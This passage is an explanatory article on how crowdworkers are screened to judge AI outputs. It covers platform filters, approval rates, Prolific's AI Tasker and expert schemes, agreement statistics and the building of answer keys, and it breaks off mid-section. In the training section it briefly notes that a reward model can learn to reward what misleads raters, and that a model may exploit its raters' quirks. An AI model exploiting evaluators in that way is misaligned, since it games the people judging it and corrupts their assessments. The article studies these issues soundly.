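# Crowdworker qualification studies and the reliability of crowd judgements of AI outputs

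## What is a qualification study, and what are crowd judgements of AI outputs used for?

Companies and researchers who build AI systems need people to judge the outputs, for example by deciding which of two chatbot answers is better, how well a translation reads, or whether a summary contains a false claim. Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks for many different clients through an online platform. Crowdworkers vary in care and ability, and a client who has never met them needs a way to tell who will do the work well. The cheapest way is a platform filter, a setting that shows a task only to workers with a given record, profile answer or badge. A qualification study, which requires more of the worker, is a short paid test that the client runs before the main study (the task whose judgements the client will use). Only workers who reach the test's pass mark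 get into the main study.

A rater is anyone who judges an AI output, whether a crowdworker, a student or an expert, and a panel is the group of raters in one study. An expert is a rater with training or professional experience in what they are judging, though studies differ widely in how much they require.

A client who sets a test wants good judgements. "Good" can mean that raters agree with one another or that they are right, and people often confuse the two. A test can ensure agreement without ensuring correctness.

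### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of its chatbot gives better answers. It asks both versions the same 500 questions and posts each pair of answers as a small task on a crowdwork platform. A worker who fits the platform filter is invited to a qualification study, where she judges twenty gold items, which are pairs for which the company has already decided the correct answer. The pass mark is 16 and she gets 17 right, so she can take part in the main study.

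To compare two versions of an AI model, a company shows a crowdworker a question and an answer from each version, without saying which version wrote which. The worker picks the better answer. Two other workers judge the same pair, and the majority decides the winner. The batch also includes an attention check, an item that tests only whether the worker is reading the instructions ("choose the right-hand answer here"). The company approves and pays for the work, then has one table row containing the question, both answers and the winner. It can use rows like this to train the next version, or count the wins to rank the two versions it has.

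The pass mark in this story comes from a real project that collected judgements of images rather than chat. To train a model that predicts which computer-generated pictures people like, *HPSv3* (2025) had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images, and reported an 80% "convergence rate" among them. Candidates then had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 randomly drawn pairs, which is roughly as often as the artists seem to have matched each other. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main study, and only pairs on which they were nearly unanimous were used for training. The test treated the artists' taste as the correct answer. That may be sensible for pictures, but every set of gold items depends on someone's choice of what counts as correct.

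Crowd judgements come in several formats. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, but the options vary. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) also let raters choose a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a nine-point scale to record how confident the rater was. In a rating task, the worker scores a single answer, commonly from 1 to 5. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both scores and pairwise choices, 31,250 judgements in all. Raters can also mark errors, as in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), where they highlight the parts of a machine translation that contain mistakes. In a yes/no fact check, the rater decides whether a claim is true, or whether a given source supports it.

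How much sense it makes to call a rater wrong depends on the format. Somebody with enough time can look up whether a claim is true, but there may be nothing to look up when choosing between two decent summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledged this early on, reporting that its authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts.

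### Training, ranking and checking the automatic judges

The use with the furthest reach is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Each human choice becomes a binary label, A won or B won. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, then ties the two rewards r(A) and r(B) to the chance that a person prefers A:

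P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn a high reward. If something such as a confident tone consistently misleads raters, the reward model will learn to reward it.

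The panels that make these judgements can be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It chose them with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the screening mainly looked at whether candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. The survey reports the contractors' ages, education and home regions (just over half came from Southeast Asia), but it found no comparable information for GPT-4 or later work.

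Crowd judgements are also used to decide which model is better. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, 428 workers on the platform Prolific compared interfaces that different AI methods had built for the same user request. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. All of the workers had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks, had approval rates above 90%, and held at least a bachelor's degree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose judgements trained it. A good result then shows that the model has learned to please those people, possibly by exploiting their quirks.

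More recently, crowd judgements have gained a third use, which is checking LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. It is fast and cheap, but researchers usually compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on it. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five workers rating each response. The judge, OpenAI's model o3, agreed with the average human score at 0.583 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A single worker agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.320. When the researchers read through cases where the judge and the crowd differed, they tended to side with the judge, which makes it hard to say what agreement with the crowd establishes.

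The choice of human raters can determine whether an LLM judge looks usable or worthless. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries with two sets of human ratings of the same summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the ratings from a panel of three experts and 0.04 with those from a panel of five crowdworkers. The experts had gone through a round of resolving their disagreements and the crowdworkers had not, so the gap does not measure how skilled either group was.

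### Agreement, reliability and validity

In the social sciences, a measurement is reliable if the same items would get the same scores again, and valid if the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that people who collect labels for AI are taking measurements and should check both reliability and validity, but that most check only whether their raters agree.

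The most direct test of reliability is to give the same person the same item twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants, three days apart, hiding their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer on 68% of 75 comparisons. Mild preferences were less consistent than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". Few researchers run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it.

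Researchers nearly always measure agreement between different raters instead, and the raw percentage flatters them. Say two raters each label 100 chatbot answers good or bad:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 60 | 10 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each of them calls 70 answers good, and two people who handed out "good" at that rate without reading a word would often coincide. Both would say "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the answers and "bad" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58 by luck alone. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

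kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

So the raters got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A widely used convention classes 0.52 as "moderate", though James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that these cut-offs are not universally accepted in the field.

Kappa can be 0 despite near-perfect agreement when almost every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test items for a flaw in their construction. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was exactly 0, because a rater who accepts every pair will match the other 99.5% of the time, whatever the items contain. The zero is very weak evidence about the two raters, and it would mislead a reader who saw only the kappa.

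Cohen's kappa also requires two raters who both label every item. Crowds seldom work that way, since one worker may label twelve items and another two hundred. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

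None of these figures depends on the truth. Here are two raters fact-checking two sentences from a chatbot:

| Sentence | Rater A | Rater B | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | true | true | false |
| "Lightning can strike the same place twice." | false | false | true |

Two raters can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong on every item. This can happen when they share a misconception or misread the instructions in the same way. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this, but most still aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expect to see it.

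Low agreement does not prove that the raters are bad. Harvey and colleagues trace faulty labels to five causes: the rater did not follow the instructions, the instructions were unclear, the item lacked the information needed to decide, the question depended on personal values, or the rater was the wrong kind for the task (for instance, an AI when the client wanted human preferences). Removing raters is among their remedies for the first and last of these, but stricter screening will not fix the other three. Screening also does not necessarily raise agreement. In OpenAI's 2022 project, the screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The test had selected for things other than agreement among raters, which makes this result less surprising.

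Gold items, which have known answers, can be used to check whether a worker's judgements are correct, so they are the natural material for a qualification study. But a client can only have them for a sample of the items, because if every answer were known, there would be no need for raters. If the sample leaves out hard or unusual cases, a worker can pass without having faced one.

### Where the raters come from now

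Most of the older evidence on crowdworkers comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform that no longer exists. It opened in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs, which Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks and which often paid a few cents. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, clients decided whether to approve or reject each piece of work, and those approvals made up much of a worker's record. Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000, but that count was not recent, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

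Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. It announced the closure in a banner on 25 August, which Annie Palmer reported for CNBC that evening, and shut the site permanently on 30 September. Amazon gave no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment". Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of users saw the banner and that most workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that its data-labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost their Mechanical Turk workers the day the site shut.

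Mechanical Turk experiments can no longer be repeated on the worker pool they recruited from. Their findings about what untrained readers notice in a text probably apply to other platforms, but their findings about Amazon's own filters and badges are more reliable for understanding those old studies than for deciding what a client should do today.

University researchers have mostly moved to general-purpose panels. *Amazon MTurk Closure*, a notice to researchers at William & Mary, an American university, asks them to amend their ethics protocols and allows Prolific as a replacement. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) advertises the company's panel to university researchers and lists comparing two AI answers among the tasks it can host. The company also claims that clients can find suitable participants through profile filters, "without qualification studies", but a profile records who someone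 is, which may not indicate how well they can judge an answer.

AI developers increasingly use firms that supply vetted experts, such as Scale AI and Mercor. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, says its network has more than five million experts and announces a funding round that values the company at $20 billion. Malone reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) that such platforms are recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. By comparison, the Prolific workers who compared interfaces in 2025 earned $16.

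## How do platforms qualify workers, and what does the label guarantee?

A client who posts a task on a crowdwork platform picks filters from a menu, such as "approval rate above 95%", "lives in the US" or "fact-checker". These filters rest on very different evidence, although they look alike in the menu. For some, the platform has checked an identity document. For others, it has tallied earlier clients' decisions or given the worker a test, and for many it relies only on what the worker reported.

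### Identity checks

Platforms first try to make sure that each account belongs to one real person. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* describes the company's checks. Applicants submit a live video selfie and a government-issued document, and Entrust's identity-verification software matches the face to the document. They also verify a phone number and an email address, and Prolific checks IP addresses to find people who run several accounts. During onboarding, it also looks for answering too fast, low effort and misuse of AI. Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass, so about 7 in every 100 applicants get in.

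The owner of a verified account can still sell or lend it. To prevent this, Prolific occasionally asks participants for a short face scan, outside studies and within a strict time limit. According to Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers*, the company also runs more than 110 checks on response quality, including some meant to catch answers that a language model wrote.

Amazon also checked the identity of Mechanical Turk workers. It required tax details before a worker's first task and ran an automated identity check, and it permanently barred anyone who failed. Workers still got around location limits. In *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) report that one of the platform's largest sources of bad data was people outside the United States who fraudulently entered US-only surveys.

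At best, an identity check shows the client that a particular person holds the account. That person may still read carelessly, know nothing about the subject, or paste the question into a chatbot.

### Approval rates and task counts

Filters based on a worker's record use the approval rate, which is the percentage of submitted tasks that clients accepted, and the task count, which is the total number accepted. A client on Mechanical Turk had 30 days to approve or reject each task, and Amazon approved it automatically if the client did nothing. Workers could hand back a task they found too hard without affecting their rating.

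Clients rarely rejected work. Hauser and colleagues cite figures from CloudResearch, whose software thousands of academics used to run studies on Mechanical Turk. These academics rejected 0.5% of 40 million tasks, and 49% of the clients had never rejected any. Research on careless survey-taking usually finds that 8 to 12% of responses are poor, so clients must have approved a lot of bad work. They had reasons to approve it, since many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment, checking answers takes time, and a rejection may punish someone who tried.

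The popular 95% approval threshold is very easy to meet. A worker whose clients reject 0.5% of her tasks has an approval rate of 99.5%. Clients would have to reject her work ten times as often before the filter excluded her.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, tested the filter's effect. In 2024 he gave the same questionnaire to 400 Mechanical Turk workers recruited without a filter and 600 who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, as well as 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, CloudResearch's own panel. It had 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the statements should tend to agree with one in each pair and disagree with the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated across the group.

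On Connect, 21 of the 27 pairs had a clearly negative correlation, and on Prolific 23 did. Among the unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers, 26 pairs had a clearly positive correlation, and the filter did not change that count. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.48 on Prolific and +0.27 among the filtered Mechanical Turk workers. Kay attributes the positive correlations to careless respondents, who tend to pick the same option, or a couple of neighbouring options, all the way down the page rather than answer at random, and so agree with both halves of a pair.

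The only pair that was not clearly positive was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican". Kay suspects that the capital letters caught workers' attention, or that workers took extra care because they thought the answer might qualify them for future studies.

He also asked participants whether they were a large language model. Everyone on Connect answered no, as did 92% on Prolific. Among the filtered Mechanical Turk workers, 22.5% answered yes and 34% answered "English", perhaps because they thought they were being asked which language they spoke. A client who wants people to compare two long English answers would have reason to worry about this, even if the workers had high approval rates.

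Kay's conclusion that data from the platform "simply cannot be trusted" applies to the average dataset, not to every worker. About 43% of the filtered workers gave positively correlated answers to the opposite statements. Many of the other 57% were probably paying attention, but the filter failed to separate them from the rest. The participants were describing their own personalities, which takes less effort than judging a text. Their carelessness suggests that workers would have done no better at judging texts, but Kay did not test that.

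A stricter threshold may work better. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) divided Mechanical Turk workers into 15 groups by approval rate and task count. He gave them two language tasks with reference answers. In one, they marked every mention of two entities in a 244-word document. In the other, they scored how positive or negative ten short texts were. Each group had about 15 workers per task.

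On the marking task, fewer than a quarter of the workers in any group with approval rates below 99% reached the score Kummerfeld counted as a good effort. Among workers at 99% or above, results improved as the task count rose. When he later recruited 92 people with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, 60 reached the score. The 99% threshold also mattered for the sentiment task, but workers with middling task counts did worse there than those with few or many. In a group of 15, one person shifts the result by almost seven percentage points, so that dip may be noise.

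Some of the improvement may come from experienced workers recognising and returning tasks that don't suit them, rather than being better at the work. On the marking task, 657 people opened it and then returned it, three times as many as finished it, and this happened most in the groups that scored best. Clients benefit either way, but being better at choosing tasks would not make workers better raters on a task they could not return.

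Kummerfeld focused mainly on how task-count requirements affect workers. Clients commonly required 5,000 approved tasks, and he concluded that 2,500 would do without much loss of quality. Tasks with such a requirement paid a median of $4.14 an hour, against $2.54 for the platform as a whole, so newcomers had to complete lower-paid work before they could qualify for better-paid tasks. On Reddit, workers reported that reaching 5,000 took them between a month and a year, with a median of 2.25 months. In the abstract, Kummerfeld describes this as full-time effort, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of forum threads.

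Workers adapted to these thresholds. One forum guide quoted by Kummerfeld advised newcomers to focus on approval milestones rather than money for their first 1,000 tasks. A high count of approved tasks therefore showed that a worker had persisted with small, low-paid jobs, which may have had little in common with judging an AI's answers.

Strict filters also leave few people to hire. Hauser and colleagues recruited an extra group of Mechanical Turk workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and found that fewer than 3,500 people on the platform met both conditions. They considered this too few for large-scale research and did not interpret the group's results.

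### Vetted lists and the Masters badge

CloudResearch responded to the weakness of approval rates by vetting Mechanical Turk workers itself. It used researchers' private lists of workers they did not want back, its own surveys with built-in quality checks, and technical signs such as a suspicious location or form-filling software. By 2022 it had assessed about 165,000 workers, put about 100,000 on an Approved list and blocked the other 65,000.

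To test the list, Hauser and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 900 people. A third came from the Approved list and a third from the blocked group. The rest came through the standard filter of the time, which required 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. All of them did the same set of exercises:

| Measure | Approved | Standard filter | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
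| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Gave an implausible price for a soda (over $20) | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers after a request not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

The highest price anyone offered for the soda was $780,000. The Approved group did best on every measure in the table, of which the reading questions are the closest to rating AI text. Software recorded 18.3% of the Approved group leaving the survey window during those questions, so more of them may have looked up answers than admitted it, though some may have left for other reasons.

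Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, but the team published its plan and data, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. A bigger limitation is that CloudResearch had built the list using quality checks much like those in the study. People who had done well on such checks before did well again, which is useful to know but expected. The study also included some classic psychology experiments, which provide more independent evidence. One tested whether seeing a high number first raises people's estimates of Chicago's population. The effect appeared in the Approved and standard groups but not in the blocked group, so the blocked workers would have spoiled an ordinary experiment as well as failing the checks.

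Amazon had its own label for good workers, the Masters badge. It used statistical models to award the badge automatically, based on approval rates, time on the platform and the variety of work a person had done. Workers could not apply for the badge, and they could lose it if their performance declined. Clients who restricted a task to Masters paid Amazon an additional fee of 5% of the worker's reward.

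*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found that the Masters badge was more informative than approval rates, even though the models behind the badge relied partly on those rates. The study used Amazon's own filters in 2024 to recruit 305 workers with no requirement, 296 with an approval rate of at least 95%, and 59 Masters. The workers answered eight questions about their mobile phone use, each in two different wordings, with all the items mixed together. The study scattered five attention checks among them. Two were simple subtractions, two were obvious statements (a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired), and one was absurd (a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad).

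At least 90% of the Masters got all five checks right, compared with fewer than 20% of workers in each of the other two groups. Shimoni and Axelrod then correlated each worker's answers to the original questions with the same worker's answers to the reworded ones. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers with no requirement. The 95% filter raised it only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. A second experiment with 647 new participants and a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results.

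A separate group of 24 Masters reported an average approval rate of 99.67%. This fits Kummerfeld's finding that a useful minimum is 99% or higher, and Shimoni and Axelrod suggest that requiring an approval rate close to the Masters' average might also improve the data. Few clients seem to have known about the Masters badge. Among 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, Shimoni and Axelrod found one that required the badge, while about a quarter set a minimum approval rate at or just above 95%.

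Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, reached the opposite conclusion about the badge. They gave 309 workers two short psychological scales and compared Masters with other workers on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people answer related questions consistently. On a self-esteem scale with half of its items worded in reverse, alpha was 0.34 for Masters and 0.76 for other workers. On a scale of positive feelings with no reversed items, it was 0.73 for Masters and 0.82 for other workers.

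Trenge and Griffith identified Masters by asking people whether they were Masters. Half of the sample said yes, and 48% of those had been on the platform for less than a year, which is surprising because the badge depended partly on time served. Respondents who agree with every statement may well have claimed the badge too, and they would lower the "Masters" score on any scale with reversed items. Shimoni and Axelrod used Amazon's filter to identify Masters, so their result is better evidence about the badge.

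The studies of the Approved list and the badge still show that, by watching workers over time, a platform can find people who read the questions and answer consistently. Neither study tested whether those people could tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

### Self-reported profiles

Many filters depend on what workers report about themselves. On Mechanical Turk, clients could pay for "Premium Qualifications", which Amazon assigned from workers' answers to optional profile questions. A worker who wanted a different label could answer differently the next time Amazon published the questions. Prolific also lets clients filter by profile answers, including education, languages and skills.

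Workers have an incentive to claim skills they lack, because claiming a skill gives them access to more studies, often better-paid ones. In *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024) report that Prolific did not verify self-reported skills, so they checked candidates themselves in three studies of software professionals. In the first two, candidates had to confirm that they worked in a team using agile methods (which build software in short cycles), and give their role and the method they used. They also had to recognise a true statement about agile development and comment in their own words on a formal definition of software quality. The researchers read the comments in batches of up to 50 candidates a day. Some people had pasted the question back as their answer, and others admitted that they knew nothing about the subject.

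In the first study 436 of 914 candidates passed, and in the second 480 of 1,000. Alami and colleagues call those who passed the "genuine" participants, but the others, more than half of the candidates, were not necessarily frauds. The first step removed everyone who said they did not work in an agile team, including anyone who said so truthfully. Researchers can use the results to estimate how many unsuitable people they may have to turn away, but not how many of those people misrepresented themselves.

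In the third study, the researchers asked candidates to write a short program, such as one that reverses a string of text, and warned them that an AI detector would check the answer. Of 200 submissions, 197 passed, but about 30% of the people who started dropped out. Alami and colleagues think that unqualified candidates probably left when they reached the programming question, because a rejected submission would have hurt their record. They also mention that this study involved interviews, which may have put some people off. If the first explanation is right, the question screened out unqualified candidates mainly by discouraging them from submitting an answer.

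In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) compared people who claimed a skill with people who did not. Each person read 48 Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. Hartmann scored their answers against his own labels, which he had checked against those of a colleague with expertise in linguistics.

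He recruited two groups of native English speakers on Prolific, 41 who listed "English language" among their skills and 25 without a background in linguistics. He also recruited seven students at his own university in Zurich, whom he chose for their high performance in linguistics classes.

| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, claimed skill in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific, non-experts | 25 | 69.0% |
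| Local linguistics students | 7 | 80.8% |

The people who claimed the skill did no better than those who did not. Hartmann doubts this means linguistic knowledge is useless for the task. He had assumed "English language" meant linguistics, since the only similar option was "English literature", but he suspects many workers understood it more broadly. He could not narrow the group to people with a linguistics degree, because he had also limited the study to women aged 20 to 27 and too few would have remained.

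With only seven students, their apparently large lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which gave them an advantage with this particular word. One student got 95.7% right, the highest score in the study, which also tested more than 40 language model configurations. A filter for native English speakers would have excluded all seven students.

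Hartmann's participants labelled text written by people, not AI outputs, so for a client who wants AI answers rated, the study is mainly a warning about qualification labels. The researcher who selected "English language" and the workers who ticked it probably understood it differently, and he could not have learned this from the platform before scoring their answers.

### Prolific's tests for AI work

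For someone collecting judgements of AI outputs, the filters that matter most now are those that platforms have built for that purpose. Prolific sells access to people it calls AI Taskers. *How Prolific is building an AI research community* (Laeber, 2025), written by a researcher at the company, describes how Prolific chose them.

The selection had two stages. The first was a general exam in verbal comprehension, pattern recognition and complex problem solving. Only people who passed it were invited to the second stage, which had three parts that Prolific designed after studying how its biggest AI customers used its participants. In the reasoning part, candidates compared AI outputs against specific criteria. In the fact-checking part, they looked for false claims in AI outputs and supplied reliable sources. In the writing part, they wrote a clear and detailed text. Laeber writes that candidates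 had to do well on all three to qualify.

Prolific has since divided the scheme into several groups. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, a help page for clients, lists these:

| Group | How people qualify |
|---|---|
| Comparative reasoning | A test: choose the better AI response by a set of criteria and justify the choice |
| Fact-checking | A test: find factual errors, highlight the passages and give references |
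| Structured writing | A test: write step-by-step instructions, for example for preparing a drink |
| Qualified AI taskers | "A combination of skill assessments" in these areas |
| Image annotation | Experience of such tasks on Prolific |
| Video annotation | Experience of such tasks on Prolific |
| Audio annotation and generation | Experience of such tasks on Prolific |

The comparative-reasoning and fact-checking tests resemble real rating work much more closely than a worker's approval record does. Candidates have to work with AI outputs and explain their decisions, which should be difficult for a careless person who ticks the same box every time. A client who needs people to compare chatbot answers has good reason to prefer workers who passed these tests to workers selected only for a 95% approval rate.

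The groups for images, video and audio rest on weaker evidence, because Prolific treats experience as a sign of "familiarity and proficiency". Experience makes a person familiar with a type of task, but it demonstrates proficiency only if someone checked the work, and people on Mechanical Turk have completed many tasks without anyone checking them. Prolific may check the quality of earlier work before it admits people, but its help page mentions only experience.

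It is also unclear what the general label covers. According to Laeber, workers need strong results in all three areas, but the help page defines Qualified AI taskers as people with proven proficiency in comparative reasoning, fact-checking "or" writing. If the "or" is literal, someone could hold the label without having shown that they can find a factual error. A client who needs that ability would be safer choosing the fact-checking group.

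Neither source gives a pass mark for any of the tests or the share of candidates who pass. More importantly, neither offers evidence that a pass predicts good work, such as a comparison between AI Taskers and ordinary participants on the same AI outputs. Prolific may have such figures, but a client who hasn't seen them cannot tell whether the fact-checking test contained obvious or subtle mistakes, or whether a person who passed found nearly all of them or just over half.

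Prolific also recommends the groups for a wider range of work than its descriptions of the tests cover. It lists evaluating computer code and creating mathematical problems among the uses of the comparative-reasoning group, but does not mention code or mathematics in the test. General skill at comparing answers may carry over to these subjects, or it may fail badly, since a rater who can't read a program can judge the answer by little except its presentation.

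### Credentials and work history

Prolific has a separate, more expensive category for tasks that need specialist knowledge. Its help page for clients, *Domain Experts*, lists specialists in languages, science and engineering, programming, healthcare, and online safety, as well as senior professionals in fields such as law and finance. According to the page, candidates take a test in the field they claim, and only the top scorers get in. Prolific also reviews their qualifications and confirms their experience in industry or research. For academics, the review covers publications and h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a person's work.

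Some Domain Experts may not have gone through all three, although a client who reads this might assume they have. Prolific's help page for participants, also titled *Domain Experts*, says that the company invites people who look suitable, and that verification "could involve" a short skills test, a check of documents, or a review of qualifications or online profiles, depending on the field. For a doctor, Prolific might confirm the medical licence with the General Medical Council, which keeps Britain's register of doctors. That check is very hard to cheat. Reviewing an online profile is a much weaker check, because people write their own profiles.

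On its page for participants, Prolific tells candidates who have not heard back that they may have missed "the threshold we're looking for this time", but it does not state the threshold. People who misrepresent their skills risk a permanent ban. Those who are accepted can expect better pay, as Prolific recommends $30 to $100 an hour.

Hartmann used the ordinary profile filter and recruited workers who had only declared a skill, whereas Prolific says it verifies its Domain Experts. His result therefore does not count against the Domain Expert scheme. Whether his task would have gone better with Prolific's Language Specialists is unknown. Prolific does not compare Domain Experts with other participants on either of its two pages.

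Credentials are good evidence that a person has learned a subject but weaker evidence that they will rate answers well, because rating also takes patience with long answers and a willingness to look things up. A licensed doctor who skims may miss an error she would have caught in her own clinic. The categories are also broad. Prolific's "STEM Expert" label covers physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, so a client who selects it for organic chemistry questions may get a physicist.

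Clients are responsible for matching experts to tasks, whether the experts come from Prolific or from a firm such as Mercor or Scale AI, and clients do not always do it. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating the answers of Google's Gemini were told to rate even answers on subjects outside their expertise. Vetting workers by field loses most of its value under such a rule.

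None of these labels shows how many of the mistakes in a chatbot's medical advice a particular doctor would find. Researchers who need to know that have to test the doctor on their own gold items.

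## How does a researcher build and run a qualification study?

A well-made qualification study is a small version of the main study. Researchers do most of the work before any candidate takes the test, when they choose the items and write the answer key.

### Defining the judgement

The researcher first has to decide exactly what raters will judge, because nobody can mark a candidate right or wrong on "quality". *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) broke quality down into six kinds of error. Raters read short texts that language models had written from tables of data, such as weather forecasts and football reports, and highlighted passages that contradicted the data, went beyond what the data could confirm, misled the reader, did not fit the text, repeated an earlier point or had some other problem.

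A pilot with a few people shows where the definition falls short. In *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026), professional programmers rated captions that a language model wrote to describe how an app's code uses personal information. The researchers had planned to ask only about accuracy, but after a pilot with two programmers they added conciseness and completeness. They also noticed that the programmers avoided giving bad ratings, because a bad rating obliged them to write a better caption themselves. This reluctance would have inflated the ratings, so the researchers replaced the writing task with a choice between two captions.

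### Writing the key

Experts then independently answer a set of possible test items, and the researcher keeps the items on which they agree. When experts disagree on an item, a candidate whose answer differs from the answer key may be as right as the person who wrote the key.

If one researcher writes the answer key alone, it may reflect little more than that researcher's taste, and the test will then select people who share it. This risk is greatest when raters are asked to choose what they prefer. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers gave the labelling firm Scale AI about 100 of their own comparisons as examples, but acknowledged that their questions had no unambiguous right answers.

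Answer keys can also come from earlier raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which people attached labels to quotes, ranked the quotes by how strongly an earlier group had agreed on their labels. For one of its two collections, it used four test questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 people had given the same answer.

Items that the experts agree on tend to be easy, so keeping only those leaves out the hard items that workers will also see in the main study. A researcher can recover some of the hard items by asking the experts to discuss their disagreements. If one expert missed a wrong date, the item has a correct answer and can stay. The researcher should drop an item if the experts still disagree because one likes a brisk tone and the other a warm one.

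### Choosing items that resemble the work

Some qualification tests measure a different skill from the judgement that the main study needs. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) required Mechanical Turk workers to score at least 90 on an English comprehension exam. The workers' job was to check whether GPT-5 had divided questions and answers into valid parts, and whether those parts matched particular passages. Reading well is a large part of that job, but a good reader can still be too lenient about what counts as a match. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used a comprehension test that was closer to the work, modelled on the two tasks workers would later do: checking facts and matching key facts.

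*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested candidates on the judging task itself. For each mathematics problem, they saw a language model's answer and reasoning, decided whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, identified the step where the mistake occurred. To qualify, they had to judge one easier problem and at least four of five harder ones correctly. The easier problem helps catch carelessness, since anyone who can judge the harder ones should not miss it.

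Attention checks catch careless workers, but a test that consists mostly of them will admit careful people who cannot do the task. Only hard items screen those people out. One way to get the difficulty about right is to draw most items at random from the main study's material, rather than picking those that look like good exam questions.

An otherwise sensible test can be much easier than the work it leads to. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to score stories by GPT-3, older story-writing models and people. They chose the workers with a test of seven five-sentence stories, two of which decided the result. A person wrote one of the two, and a trigram model generated the other. A trigram model chooses each word based only on the two words before it, so its output is close to nonsense.

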